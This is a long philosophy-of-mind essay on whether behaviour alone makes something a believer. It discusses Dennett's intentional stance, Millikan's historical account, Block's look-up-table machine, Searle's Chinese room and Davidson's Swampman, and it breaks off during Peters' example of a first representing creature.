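The American philosopher Daniel Dennett agreed with Millikan that natural selection made people rational, but he did not think this is what makes them believers. He held that anything is a believer if people can reliably predict its behavior by treating it as a rational believer. If he is right, something that keeps showing the marks of belief cannot turn out to lack beliefs, the way fool's gold turns out not to be gold, because having beliefs requires nothing beyond those marks.

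### Three ways to predict what a thing will do

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) gives the fullest short statement of this view. It compares three strategies of prediction. Someone who takes the physical stance works out what a thing is made of and applies the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. Someone who takes the design stance ignores the physical details and assumes that the thing will work as designed. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring this way, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The design stance fails when the thing breaks, or when someone fills the clock with liquid helium.

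The intentional stance is a third strategy, which people use on one another all day:

1. Decide to treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out which beliefs it ought to have. These are, roughly, all the truths that bear on its interests and that its experience has put within reach.
3. Work out which desires it ought to have, starting with survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and adding whatever it takes to be a means to these.
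4. Predict that it will act to satisfy those desires in the light of those beliefs.

A false belief needs a special explanation, such as a lie or a trick of the light, and that explanation relies on the person having many true beliefs. For example, someone who wrongly believes there is a snake on the barstool still has the true belief that they are in a bar.

Dennett claims that a system is a believer "in the fullest sense" if its behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" in this way. He means this as an account of what believing is, which is a stronger claim than saying that such behaviour is a good sign of belief.

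One objection is that the definition counts everything as a believer. A lectern could be described as a rational agent that believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. Dennett replies that this description adds no predictive power, since we already knew the lectern would stay put and chose its supposed beliefs to fit. Treating a chess opponent as rational does help with prediction. Most positions allow many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen are worth considering, and a player who assumes that the opponent wants to win can ignore the rest.

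Another worry is that belief would then exist only from the viewpoint of an observer who isn't clever enough to predict behaviour using physics. Robert Nozick suggested imagining Martians who could predict human behaviour particle by particle, without thinking of people as having beliefs. Dennett answers that these Martians could predict the exact finger movements with which a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, but would miss the fact that countless other movements, by this broker or another, would have had the same effect on the market.

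He also imagines a contest in which a Martian and a human both overhear Mrs Gardner on the telephone. She asks her husband, who is coming home within the hour with his boss, to pick up a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will soon stop in the drive and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian reaches the same prediction only by calculating, among many other things, how the car will slow down at an intersection five miles away and so avoid a collision. The human's success would look like magic to the Martian. An observer can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but not whether it works.

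Dennett's view is less crude than the behaviourism described earlier, because he thinks the behaviour he has in mind requires complex internal structure. One might call a thermostat's state the belief that the room is too cold, but if somebody connected the same device to a water tank, that state would be about the water level. Adding eyes, ears, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel would each make the thermostat more complicated inside and reduce the number of other jobs it could do unchanged. Eventually only one reading of its states would be practical, and Dennett says it would then have beliefs about heat and about this room. He thinks the transition from thermostats to people is gradual, with no sharp point at which belief begins.

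### What makes a pattern real

Dennett still needs to explain how beliefs can be real if they are only a pattern that shows up from a certain point of view. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he starts his answer with a frame of printed dots. The frame has ten rows of ninety dots, and each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, forming five black bars. He prints the frame several times with different amounts of random noise.

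A sender can always transmit one of these frames by listing all 900 dots, which takes 900 bits. If the noise is light, a shorter message will do, such as "ten black, ten white and so on, except for the following dots." As the noise increases, the list of exceptions grows, until the message is no shorter than the full list. Dennett says a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has found that description. By this test, a noisy pattern can be real, and so can a pattern that only creatures with certain eyes or interests would notice.

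His second example is the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway. It runs on a grid of cells, each either on or off. At every step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three comes on or stays on, and every other cell goes off. These rules are the entire physics of this world, but one can in principle build a working computer in it that plays chess. An observer who knows only the rules for cells can predict everything perfectly by following a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps. An observer who realises that the cells are playing chess can instead predict the next move by working out White's best one. This second method sometimes fails, because the program may play badly or stray debris may break the machine, but it is the only one a person could carry out in their head.

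Dennett thinks that talk of belief relates to the brain as talk of chess relates to the cells. We can easily predict that people will duck when someone throws a brick at them, but we could not hope to do so by tracing light from the brick to the eye and signals from nerve to nerve. He compares beliefs to centres of gravity. No one could cut a boat's centre of gravity out of it, but sailors are right to care how low it is. Astrologers also think they see patterns in human affairs, but no one has ever got rich by betting on those patterns, "only by selling the patterns to others".

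This is a strong case, and anyone who claims that a system only passes as a rational believer, as XYZ passes for water, has to answer it.

### A few streets of Stockholm

Millikan replies in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind* that Dennett has left out what makes predictions from the intentional stance reasonable. According to her, someone taking this stance assumes nothing about a thing's history, and nothing about its mechanism except that its head isn't full of jelly. They must then reason directly from past behaviour to future behaviour, concluding that because most of what the thing has done fits a rational pattern, what it does next probably will too.

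She has two objections to this reasoning. The first is that it explains nothing. If all the boys in a room were born on weekdays, and Johnny is one of them, it follows that Johnny was born on a weekday, but that doesn't explain why he was. Dennett has a fair answer to this objection. A sign reading "Free Lunch" will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and changing what the sign means to passers-by will change the crowd far more than changing its colour will. For Dennett, finding a predictive pattern of this sort is finding a cause. The boys' birthdays are not such a pattern, since moving Johnny into the room could not change the day he was born.

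Her second and stronger point is that people observe only a number of separate acts, a tiny fraction of what the creature might do, and never a general disposition to behave rationally. What is rational also differs from one situation to the next, so rational behaviour isn't one simple, recurring feature like the colour of emeralds. Millikan compares the observer to someone who can see only a small corner of a sheet of paper, where the ink marks look a lot like the odd arrangement of streets around Peter's house in Stockholm. That person has to judge from the corner whether the marks on the rest of the sheet will look like the rest of Stockholm.

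The other marks on the sheet will also match the city if someone drew them by copying the city or an earlier map of it. If somebody spilled the ink, the resemblance in one corner is a fluke and gives no reason to expect a match elsewhere. The observer may extend the pattern beyond the corner only by supposing that the sheet has the right sort of history.

A run of sensible behaviour is like the corner of the sheet. Dennett himself insists that many different mechanisms could produce rational behaviour, and Millikan points out that there must be many more that would produce it for a while and then fail when circumstances changed slightly. People who expect it to continue are therefore reasoning, usually without noticing, in four steps:

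1. This creature has behaved so aptly, in such varied circumstances, that accident is not a credible explanation.
2. So natural selection, or something that natural selection designed, made it to behave rationally.
3. So it has a general disposition to behave rationally, which extends to circumstances in which nobody has seen it.
4. So it will probably behave rationally next time.

Only flexible behaviour supports the first step. Tortoises have done very well by pulling their heads into their shells, but they respond to almost every danger this way. Millikan reserves the term "real rationality" for creatures that respond to the same immediate stimulus in different ways depending on the wider situation. She allows that a frog might barely conceivably have come by accident to flick its tongue at the right angle for catching flies, but she thinks it ridiculously improbable that a creature would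 acquire full rationality by accident.

The middle steps also limit how far observers may extend the pattern, a limit they could not work out from a record of good behaviour alone. Millikan says that a small machine's skill at chess is no reason to think it will have the sense to avoid harmful magnetic fields. It plays well because it was designed for chess, so observers may expect the pattern to continue in its next move but not in its conduct generally.

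Millikan concludes that the design stance is more basic than the intentional stance and supports it. This seems right as a claim about how people can reasonably predict one another, and Dennett accepts much of it. His first answer to why the intentional strategy works on people is that evolution designed them to be rational. He calls this true but "strikingly uninformative", because it leaves out how the machinery works.

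### Does design make a believer?

So far Millikan has shown that design gives people their reason for expecting more rational behaviour. She also wants to conclude that being rational consists partly in being designed to be rational, and she uses an example of Dennett's to reach that conclusion.

Magnets attract iron, and the tiny magnetic regions inside them point the same way. Dennett imagines asking physicists whether they would call something a magnet if it attracted iron without this internal alignment. He thinks they would reply that if they ever met such an object, they would have much more important things to worry about than its name, because their whole picture of magnetism depends on attraction and alignment occurring together. He says the same about a believer with a head full of sawdust. If he ever met a plausible one, his theory of mind would fail, and that would worry him far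 more than what to call the thing.

Millikan quotes this with approval and applies it to history. On her view, a creature that behaved rationally without a history of selection would wreck the science of minds, just as the unaligned magnet would wreck physics. This is why she compares designed believers with aligned magnets. She concludes that rationality does not depend only on a thing's present dispositions.

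The example does not support so strong a conclusion. Dennett's physicists decline to say whether the odd object is a magnet, but they do not deny that it is one. If the case is too remote to be worth deciding, it has not been decided in Millikan's favour either.

Alignment is also a poor match for design. A magnet attracts because its magnetic regions are aligned now, and the corresponding feature of a person is the present organisation of the brain. Selection corresponds to whatever first aligned those regions, but a rock magnetised by lightning is as much a magnet as a bar magnetised in a factory. Taken at face value, then, the example supports the view that present structure makes something a believer and history only explains how it came to have that structure.

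The Stockholm example has a similar limit. Suppose someone did spill the ink and, by a preposterous fluke, it matched the whole city. Nobody who saw only one corner of the sheet would have had reason to expect the rest to match. But a visitor who had compared the entire sheet with the streets could use it to find Peter's house. The right history is needed to make it reasonable to expect the rest to match, but the ink can match the city without that history.

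Millikan could answer that the sheet would still not be a map, because if one line ran a block too far north, a map would be wrong about that street, while a stain would only differ from it. This is a good answer, but it depends on her argument that only a history of selection can set a standard that a thing can fail to meet, and she needs to defend that argument separately. The projection argument by itself shows that design is our evidence for lasting rationality, but not that belief consists in design.

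It does show, though, that even on Dennett's view, people who judge by behaviour are relying on more than behaviour. His definition requires *reliable* predictability, which no finite record of behaviour can establish. Anyone applying the definition needs a reason to think the pattern will hold in untried cases, and that reason has to come from what the thing is like inside or how it came about.

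Dennett had another objection to putting design first. In *Back from the Drawing Board*, Dennett (1993) replied to an earlier paper of Millikan's by denying that evolutionary history supplies plain facts about what anything is for. In his view, biologists who say what a trait is for are interpreting evolution from the intentional stance, as people do when they say what somebody believes. Functions would then be as open to rival interpretations as beliefs are, so basing beliefs on functions would not make beliefs any more definite. He admitted that he had not yet persuaded many philosophers of this "shocking line".

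Millikan answers that interpreting a person involves a difficulty that interpreting nature does not. What someone means by one word or thought may depend on everything else they believe, so an interpreter can change one attribution and compensate by changing others. But nature has no beliefs and draws no inferences. Selection can leave a particular function unclear, as with the peacock's tail, which is a compromise between flying and attracting a mate, but this unclarity doesn't spread to other functions. Poor evidence about the past also doesn't make the past itself indefinite. Millikan has the stronger argument here, since which effects helped a creature's ancestors to survive is a question about what happened, even where nobody can now find out.

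Dennett also agrees with Millikan about the role of history in one case. Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, describes a device in an American soft-drink machine that accepts US quarters. Someone ships it to Panama, where for years the quarter-balboa was struck from the same stock as the quarter, and such machines could not tell the two apart. The device's present workings don't settle whether, when it first accepts a Panamanian coin, it has detected the coin correctly or mistaken it for a quarter. Dennett says, "along with Millikan", that this depends on whether somebody chose the device for its ability to detect the Panamanian coins. If it arrived in Panama by mistake, its first acceptance means nothing, but later ones will mean something once the owners notice how useful it is and put it to work.

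Dennett applies the same rule to people, so his disagreement with Millikan is narrower than their slogans make it seem. He agrees that past selection can help determine what a state means. But he denies that there is any deeper fact about its meaning beyond what the best interpretation gives, while Millikan thinks the history of selection is that deeper fact.

### A machine that looks up every reply

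Other philosophers have argued, without appealing to history, that behaviour is not enough for having beliefs. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that holds a sensible typed conversation for an hour.

1. Programmers list every conversation that two people could type in an hour and in which one party's contributions are all sensible.
2. A judge types a first remark. The machine finds the listed conversations that begin with that remark, picks one, and types its second line.
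3. The judge types something else. The machine finds a conversation that begins with all three lines so far and types the fourth.
4. It continues in this way until the hour is up.

The machine has a sensible reply to whatever the judge types, but Block says that it is no more intelligent than a toaster and that all the intelligence its replies show belongs to the programmers. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the kind of information processing that produces it, a view he calls psychologism. Psychologism allows a thinker to process information differently from people, but it excludes a machine that only looks up its replies in a list.

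The list would be very long. Block starts from the psychologist George Miller's estimate that there are about 10^30 grammatical English sentences of twenty words. He supposes, arbitrarily by his own account, that 10^15 of these make sense and that an hour's conversation contains about a hundred of them. That gives (10^15)^100, or 10^1500, conversations. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms, so every atom would have to store about 10^1420 conversations.

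Block replies that he is asking what intelligence is, so such a machine only has to be conceivable. This is a fair argument against a definition of belief or intelligence in terms of behaviour, because the definition has to hold for any machine that behaves in the right way, including one that nobody could build.

Dennett's main answer is that looking things up need not be mindless. A navigator at sea looks up the ship's position in tables that somebody calculated in advance, which is a sign of foresight. If Oscar Wilde had lain awake every night composing witty replies for later use, they would still have been his witticisms. A look-up table of good answers would leave people unsure who the intelligent agent was, but not whether there was one. Even if Dennett is right, this gives Block most of what he wanted. The navigator understands what the tables are for, and Wilde wrote his own lines.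 If the programmers did the thinking behind the machine's replies, then the machine produced the behaviour without being the thinker.

Dennett's argument about size is stronger. In *True Believers*, he notes that as designers add to what a system can do, the complexity it needs tends to explode, so ten per cent more inputs may require a system many times as complicated. A brain is finite and fast and copes with endless new situations, so it must be using some compact and general method. In the actual world, therefore, an hour of good, open-ended conversation is excellent evidence against a look-up table. Millikan's argument about design has the same form. Dennett takes behaviour as evidence of a compact method, and Millikan takes it as evidence of a history of selection, because the alternatives are wildly improbable. But behaviour can be good evidence of intelligence without being what intelligence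 consists in, which is all Block's argument needs.

### The Chinese room

John Searle's argument goes further than Block's, because it aims to show that even the right sort of processing is not enough. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he attacked the idea that a computer could understand a story simply by running the right program. Programs of the time could answer questions about simple stories. For example, a program could be given a story in which a man ordered a hamburger, found it burned to a crisp and stormed out of the restaurant without paying, and it could answer that the man did not eat the hamburger.

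Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with a stock of Chinese characters and a book of rules in English. People outside pass in a story and some questions, all in Chinese. He uses the rules to choose which characters to pass back, identifying each character by its shape alone. The rules are so good that his answers read like a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word of the story or even know that it is a story. He has done everything a computer does when it runs a program, so Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

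The best-known reply is that the whole system understands Chinese, and Searle is only one part of it, along with the rule book, the stock of characters and his notes. He need not understand Chinese himself, just as no single nerve cell understands English. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

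This answer is weaker than it looks. If Searle had really memorised rules good enough for fluent conversation, his brain might have two largely separate sets of abilities. Asked in English, he would truthfully say that he understood none of the Chinese. Someone who asked in Chinese would get a different answer, and it begs the question to assume that only the English answer counts. So Searle has shown that someone can carry out the steps of a program without understanding what it is about, but not that nothing in the room understands. His opponents have explained how the system could understand even though the man does not, but they have not shown that it does.

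Searle thinks intentionality depends on the causal powers of the brain, rather than on behaviour or programs. He holds that brains produce intentionality biologically, much as glands produce milk, and that a computer simulation of a brain no more thinks than a simulation of a storm gets anyone wet. Other things might think, but they would need causal powers equal to the brain's, and he leaves it to science to find out which things have them. But he doesn't say what these powers are, apart from the power to produce intentionality, so when he treats the computer as a case like XYZ, he can't identify the equivalent of H2O that it lacks.

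Block says somewhat more about what is missing, since he can describe a kind of processing that doesn't count. Millikan says the most, because she identifies the missing ingredient as a history of selection and explains how it could give a state something to be right or wrong about. She also disagrees with Searle about artefacts. He holds that the coin detector means something only because people use it for a purpose, while their own minds have original meaning. Dennett rejects this contrast and counts Millikan as an ally on this point.

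These three requirements are independent of one another. An accidental double of a person would meet Block's, because it would process information as the person does, and Searle's, because its brain would have all the causal powers he asks for, but it would not meet Millikan's.

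## Would an exact physical copy with no history have beliefs?

In 1987 the American philosopher Donald Davidson described a copy of himself that has become better known than Millikan's accidental double. Davidson is standing near a swamp when lightning strikes a dead tree. His body dissolves into its elements, and by coincidence the tree turns into his physical replica, made of different molecules. The replica, Swampman, moves into Davidson's house and seems to go on writing his articles, and nobody can tell the difference. But Davidson held that Swampman can't recognise Davidson's friends, because he has never met them or anyone else. Davidson also did not see how Swampman could mean anything by the sounds he makes or have any thoughts.

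Like Millikan's double, Swampman has every behavioural mark of belief and the same inner organisation as the original. Behaviourists and functionalists must therefore both count him as a believer.

### Two missing histories

Swampman lacks both a personal history and an evolutionary one. Davidson was thinking of personal history, since Swampman never learned a word or made a friend. Millikan was thinking mainly of evolution. A person could have the usual evolutionary history without the usual personal one if severe electric shocks had produced all the connections in their brain. Millikan holds that thoughts need both. Personal history determines which things a person's thoughts are about, and evolutionary history determines how personal history does this.

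Ludwig (1996), in *Duplicating Thoughts*, separates the undisputed claims in Davidson's remarks about Swampman from the widely disputed ones. Everyone can agree that Swampman recognises no one and remembers nothing from before the lightning, because recognising and remembering require past contact. It doesn't follow that he has no thoughts. People who forget where their house is still mean *house* by "house"; otherwise they could not ask where they live.

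Davidson says that Swampman means nothing by "house" because he did not learn the word in the right setting. Ludwig asks what learning a word involves. If it involves consciously working out the word's meaning, then people have hardly learned any of the words they use. If it is just some causal process that leaves a person disposed to use the word as others do, then Swampman is no worse off than anyone else. Davidson could answer that the process has to involve houses, or people who have dealt with houses, but he and his critics disagree about exactly that requirement.

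Even people who think that beliefs depend only on the brain should admit that Swampman doesn't have all of Davidson's beliefs. When Swampman thinks "I am late", the thought is about Swampman, not Davidson. Davidson may think of somebody as "the man I met last Friday in my office", but the same description refers to nobody when Swampman uses it, because he met nobody last Friday. The dispute is therefore about whether Swampman has any beliefs at all.

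Ludwig finds intuition "remarkably silent" on that question, which weakens Davidson's case, since Davidson offered little besides intuition. Ludwig then imagines that he is such a copy and came into existence just after the original Ludwig finished the first sentence of the paper. He would falsely believe that a journal had invited him to write it, that he had a deadline and that he was married. Such a creature, with many false beliefs, seems conceivable. Millikan would not accept this thought experiment as evidence, for the same reason that she rejects other imaginary counterexamples.

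### Which mental states the argument covers

In her 1984 book, Millikan denied that the double would have ideas, beliefs, intentions, aspirations, fears or hopes, which are all intentional states. She didn't list pain or itching, and in *In Defense of Proper Functions* she speaks of the double scratching when it itches. Her reasoning gives no ground for adding them, because it concerns states that can be true or false, or fulfilled or unfulfilled. If pain is a feeling that isn't about anything, someone could accept her argument about beliefs and still hold that the double feels pain when it burns its hand.

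For some philosophers, the question extends to whether Swampman is conscious. Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, discusses the view that a conscious experience simply is a state with representational content that meets some further conditions. One of Michael Tye's conditions is that the content is in a position to affect beliefs and desires. Tye and Fred Dretske both combine this view with teleosemantics, the family of theories that explain what a state represents by the functions of the systems that make or use it. If those functions depend on history, the combination implies that Swampman feels nothing. According to Peters, Dretske accepted this result, while Tye at first held that Swampman would be conscious but later adopted Dretske's view.

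Denying that Swampman has experiences is a much bigger step than denying that he has beliefs. People would be mistaken about what his words mean if he had no beliefs, but if he also had no experiences, it wouldn't matter to him whether a surgeon used an anaesthetic. Millikan's argument is about beliefs, so concluding from it that he feels no pain would require a separate argument that pain is a kind of representation.

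### Is the dispute only about words?

William James described a camping party who walked around a tree to get a better view of a squirrel on its trunk, while the squirrel kept to the opposite side with its stomach always towards them. The campers argued about whether they had gone around the squirrel. They had if going around something means being to the east of it, then the north, then the west, then the south, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. Usually a person who does one also does the other, so past use of the phrase doesn't settle what to say when someone does only one.

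Millikan worries that Swampman may be a case like this. When a man thinks of his wife, four things are normally true:

- Natural selection gave his ancestors the genes for a brain that can develop thoughts.
- His wife, through past dealings with him, helped to cause his ability to think of her.
- His brain has the wiring that supports perception, inference and action.
- His present dispositions connect his thoughts with her, so that he forms beliefs about her when he sees or hears her, and his plans concerning her mostly affect her.

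Swampman has the wiring and, it seems, the dispositions, but neither of the histories. Perhaps people can choose whether to call what he does "thinking".

Karen Neander had argued that philosophers should not meddle with how biologists define species, which plainly excludes Swampman from *Homo sapiens*. Millikan agrees about the biology but asks what depends on deferring to it. She says anyone who takes part in the debate has to show that it is about more than words.

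One of Millikan's own examples makes her position harder to defend. In the nineteenth century some people resisted the idea of nonconscious thought because it sounded like a contradiction. She calls this resistance a "wrongheaded essentialist scruple". If nonconscious states are enough like thoughts in every other way that matters, they can be called thoughts. A defender of Swampman can say the same about states that are exactly like thoughts except for their history. To reply, Millikan has to show that history matters to something people need the concept of thought for. She offers two such things, the science of psychology and the reference of thoughts.

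### Why human psychology would not cover Swampman

Millikan's real kinds are groups whose members are alike for a reason. *Millikan's Historical Kinds* places this idea in a tradition going back to the nineteenth-century writer William Whewell. For Whewell, a kind was a class that people could make general and probably true assertions about, even if they couldn't define it. He gave the example of dogs, asking "who can define a dog?" even though anyone can say true things about them.

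Millikan uses real kinds to defend psychology against an argument about species. Michael Ghiselin and David Hull had argued that a species is one large, scattered individual with organisms as its parts. Since the parts of a thing need not resemble one another, Hull concluded that there is no human nature. That would also seem to rule out a science of human psychology, a result Millikan calls "plain wrong". A student can learn how people in general respond to conditioning by training one friend to blink for smiles. People are alike for historical reasons, and a science can rely on this likeness.

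Davidson belongs to at least two real kinds, each of which supports inferences about different properties. He and Swampman share an exact inner constitution, so anyone who examined Swampman could learn that Davidson is tall, speaks French with an accent and can be persuaded to play the piano. Davidson also shares a history with all other human beings. A researcher who examined some of them could learn about his reflexes but not about his languages or talents. Davidson shares one kind with Swampman and another with other people, but it doesn't follow that other people share a kind with Swampman.

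It is tempting to reply that there must be a kind that includes them all, since whatever is true of people in general is presumably true of Swampman. Millikan considers this argument:

1. Because humans generally have a salivation reflex, Davidson probably has one.
2. Because Davidson has a salivation reflex, Swampman probably has one.
3. So, because humans generally have a salivation reflex, Swampman probably has one.

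Millikan accepts the argument as sound but says that "because" changes its meaning between the premises and the conclusion. In the premises it is causal. Davidson resembles other humans because they inherited their genes from the same pool, and Swampman resembles Davidson because the two have the same inner constitution. But no causal connection runs from humans in general to Swampman. In the conclusion, "because" means only that the conclusion follows logically from the premises. A science needs an empirical reason why the things it covers are alike, so no single science covers both humans and Swampman.

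Millikan adds that no purely physical description would pick out a class containing humans and swamp-people and little else. By changing one molecule at a time, one could in principle turn Swampman into an elephant, a starfish or the Eiffel Tower without crossing a natural boundary. A functionalist might instead define the class by what its members do, whatever they are made of. In that case, she says, we can infer nothing about the members beyond what follows from the definition by logic or mathematics.

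The weak point is the claim that only logic connects Swampman's reflex with everyone else's. Swampman's mouth waters for the same reason other people's do, because nerves run from the tongue to the brain and from there to the glands. A physiologist's explanation of the reflex therefore covers Swampman too, in the same sense of "because". The class that includes him and other people has no sharp edge, but neither does the class of chairs, which Millikan counts as a rough real kind even though a carpenter could turn a chair into a table by small steps.

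A creature can also fall outside human psychology and still have beliefs. Suppose intelligent creatures evolved on another planet. They would share no ancestors with humans, so human psychology would not cover them, for the same reason that it does not cover Swampman. But they would have their own history of selection, so on Millikan's account of proper function they could have beliefs.

Swampman's lack of purposes must be what excludes him, and Millikan says so at the end of her discussion of kinds. Nothing in his head is an adaptation for forming beliefs or removing contradictions, so nothing determines whether he is using his brain correctly. She says that if his brain would make good soup for cannibals, making soup is as much its function as thinking is. This repeats her earlier argument about proper function, and the discussion of real kinds adds no new reason to accept it.

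### What would Swampman's thoughts be about?

Millikan's other argument is about reference. When Davidson's wife comes into the room, Swampman forms the state that Davidson would have formed, and he talks to her and passes her the salt. It is natural to think that his present dispositions connect his thoughts with her, and that he needs no history for that. Millikan argues that they can't, in the following steps:

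1. Swampman's actual dealings with things don't settle what his thoughts are about. He may never come across molybdenum in his life. He may see his wife's sister Elise in the garden, take her for his wife and never find out.
2. So his dispositions have to include what he would do in circumstances that never arise.
3. Not every possible circumstance can count. In some of them he lives on Twin Earth and drinks XYZ. If those counted equally, the fact that he actually lives on Earth would make no difference to what he thinks about.
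4. Some principle must therefore select the circumstances that count, and it must do so on the basis of his actual situation.
5. Nobody has a principle that does this without appealing to history.

Millikan puts most of her effort into the last step. If we count only circumstances that contain things that actually exist, we still have to say how far those things may change. Davidson's wife could put on a disguise designed so that Swampman would never recognise her again, or farmers could replace every apple with an oblong orange variety. We also have to say how far things may move. If they may move anywhere, what Swampman is thinking of will depend on whether one of Davidson's friends has a lookalike in Australia.

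Swampman's equipment raises the same difficulty. If he is nearly blind, he should presumably have glasses, but it is unclear whether he may also have a telescope, or an electron microscope and its manual. It is also unclear whether to count what he would do among mechanical rabbits at Disneyland or in a laboratory full of illusions. Even with the right list of circumstances, there would still be no agreed way of combining his reactions to get a single object for each thought.

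Millikan objects that an appeal to normal conditions must specify whose conditions are normal. The average conditions of human life are those of a historical species to which Swampman doesn't belong, and he has no past of his own to average over. Average conditions would not help much even with a human being, since a person at a magicians' convention can be fooled while breathing ordinary air at ordinary pressure. People also learn to recognise things under different conditions. Millikan can tell a beech from an elm at some distance, which Putnam could not, and she can tell a viola from a violin by sight up close but not from thirty feet away. She thinks the conditions that matter for a person's concept depend on how that person acquired it.

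This is a serious problem for anyone who appeals to dispositions without saying more. But it is an argument by elimination, and Millikan admits that challenging others to produce a principle is "not the best way of arguing". She also has to show that appealing to history works better. Davidson's own past includes mistakes and bad lighting, and she agrees that averaging over it would not give the right answer. She relies instead on her account of Normal conditions, the ones that explain past successes, so the argument from reference can be no stronger than that account.

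Millikan's conclusion is also stronger than her examples support. She says that present dispositions place no limits on what Swampman refers to, but the examples show only that it is hard to draw an exact line between the circumstances that count and those that don't. If several ways of drawing it are reasonable, Swampman's word "elm" might be indeterminate between elms and beeches but still definitely not refer to violins. To show that his words refer to nothing at all, Millikan would have to show that even absurd ways of drawing the line are as good as reasonable ones.

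*Teleosemantics and Swampman* defends a position between Millikan's and the functionalist's. It starts from the theory that the cortex builds working models of regularities in the world, as an orrery models the motions of the planets. A model represents whatever served as its template. Davidson's house was the template for a model in Davidson's brain. The matching structure in Swampman's brain fits the house just as well, but it had no template, so it doesn't represent the house, just as a chance pattern on a piece of toast doesn't represent the Virgin Mary.

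Swampman can still use the structure to get around, as a hiker could use a rock that happened to have the layout of the house. The paper therefore allows him beliefs and desires, and distinguishes them by how the brain uses its models. A model works as a belief when the senses update it to match the world, and as a desire when it guides action towards what will satisfy the creature. But Swampman's beliefs are not strictly true or false. Other people can assign them contents for convenience, for example by saying that he opened the door because he expected to see his mother. This explains why it would feel natural to call him a believer. But the paper concedes less than it seems to, because beliefs that can't be false lack the feature that a theory of intentionality was supposed to explain.

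### How long would he be without beliefs?

Davidson and Millikan describe Swampman when he forms or soon afterwards. Lalor asks what happens next. Suppose the original is raising a hand to shoo away a fly when his copy appears. The copy's hand starts to move in the same way. If there is no fly near the copy, the hand will presumably stop, but if there is one, the copy will follow it with his eyes and mutter about it. Lalor claims that by this point the states that control the hand are about the fly, even if they were about nothing an instant earlier.

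For Lalor, something must cause a creature's states to fit its particular surroundings, and evolution and learning are just the usual causes. He contrasts the copy with a second one that a miracle keeps moving from planet to planet, so fast that it never completes a single look. Each planet has its own insects that look just like flies, but the second copy has no thoughts about any of them, because nothing ties it to one place.

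It is unclear whether Millikan can accept even a slower version of this. Lalor reads her and Neander as holding that learning can't get started without an evolutionary history, so Swampman can only "replica-learn". But Richmond (2025), in *What Really Lives in the Swamp?*, lists Millikan among the writers who count learning as a form of selection and can therefore say that even Swampman acquires some selectional history in his first morning. Millikan's definition of proper function seems to favour Richmond's reading. If Swampman tries several ways of opening a stiff door and keeps using the one that works, his later movements are copies of earlier ones and exist because the earlier ones opened the door. That appears to be enough to give them a direct proper function.

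If the generous reading is right, Millikan's argument that Swampman has no beliefs applies when he steps out of the swamp but perhaps not a month later. If the strict reading is right, he could live in Davidson's house for forty years, learn Italian and argue with the neighbours without ever having a belief. That is far harder to accept than the claim that he has no beliefs in his first few minutes.

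### Functions that do not depend on the past

Lalor grants Millikan that a new copy's organs have no functions. Suppose a man has a heart attack and at that moment a copy of him appears, clutching its chest. According to Lalor, nothing is wrong with the copy, although something is wrong with the man. One could just as well judge the copy by Klingon anatomy as by human anatomy, and find that the blocked artery was fine and other parts of the heart were failing.

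Louise Antony defended the opposite view of such patients in *Equal Rights for Swamp-Persons* (1996). According to Richmond, she argued that an oncologist would be just as interested in treating a patient from the swamp as one from Dallas. Medicine seems to need a distinction between health and disease that doesn't depend on where the patient came from.

Millikan can answer this, since she allows that Swampman's organs can work well or badly relative to the interests of an observer, such as a doctor. But that answer makes his illness depend on somebody else. If he can feel pain, which her argument leaves open, then a tumour is bad for him even if no doctor ever sees him. Medicine would then have a standard that needs no history. But pain wouldn't give Millikan's opponents a standard of truth, because it can make one state of Swampman's body worse for him than another without determining what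 his thoughts are about.

Some defenders of teleosemantics have looked for functions that would do both jobs without depending on a creature's past. Richmond mentions Bence Nanay's 2014 proposal of forward-looking functions. On a view of this sort, what a trait is for depends on what it can do for the creature from now on. Swampman's heart would be for pumping from the start, because pumping will keep him alive, and his states could represent things for similar reasons.

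Tye once made a related proposal about Swampman. If a creature has no design, its normal conditions are those of the place where it has settled, provided it is doing well there. Peters answers with the example of a creature whose new inner state makes it run away from a harmless slithery animal. The running only wastes energy, so on Tye's proposal the state represents nothing. Then the slithery animals catch a disease that would kill the creature. Running away now keeps it alive, so on Tye's proposal the same state comes to represent the animals, though nothing in the creature or its behaviour has changed.

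This is a problem for Tye, who thinks that the right sort of content makes a state conscious. On his view, an infection in one animal could bring about an experience in another. The example is a much weaker objection to a forward-looking account of belief, since anyone who accepts Putnam's verdict on Twin Earth can allow that a change in the surroundings might change what a state is about.

Millikan's earlier objections about diseased hearts and normal conditions are harder for forward-looking accounts to answer. A heart that will never pump again will contribute nothing from now on, so a defender has to explain, without mentioning the past, why its function is still to pump.

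### Creatures that really lived

Many defenders of historical accounts reply that Swampman is a fiction, and that a theory of actual minds need not cover him. Millikan ends *On Swampkinds* by wondering whether he is even possible. Biologists had told her that large molecules such as haemoglobin form only through long chains of reactions in the right order, because their ingredients don't stick together when they simply collide. Physics seems to allow Swampman to form another way, if Davidson decomposed in the swamp and the motion of every particle were then reversed. But a Swampman who formed like that would be running backwards. Light would stream out of his eyes, and his last meal would gradually turn back into fresh hamburgers. Millikan doubts that he could start running forwards soon enough to carry on Davidson's work.

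Peters replaces Swampman with a creature that must have existed:

1. People have states that represent things, and they descend from creatures that had none. So at some point there was a first creature with such a state, or with what would become one. Peters calls it C1.
2. By a random mutation, C1 acquires an inner state that occurs when something dangerous is near, say a snake, and makes C1 flee.
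3. C1 lives longer as a result and passes the state on to its offspring.
4. In the offspring the state has a short selectional history, so on a historical account it represents snakes. In C1 it has no such history and represents nothing.
5. Yet C1 and its offspring behave in exactly the same way when they meet a snake.

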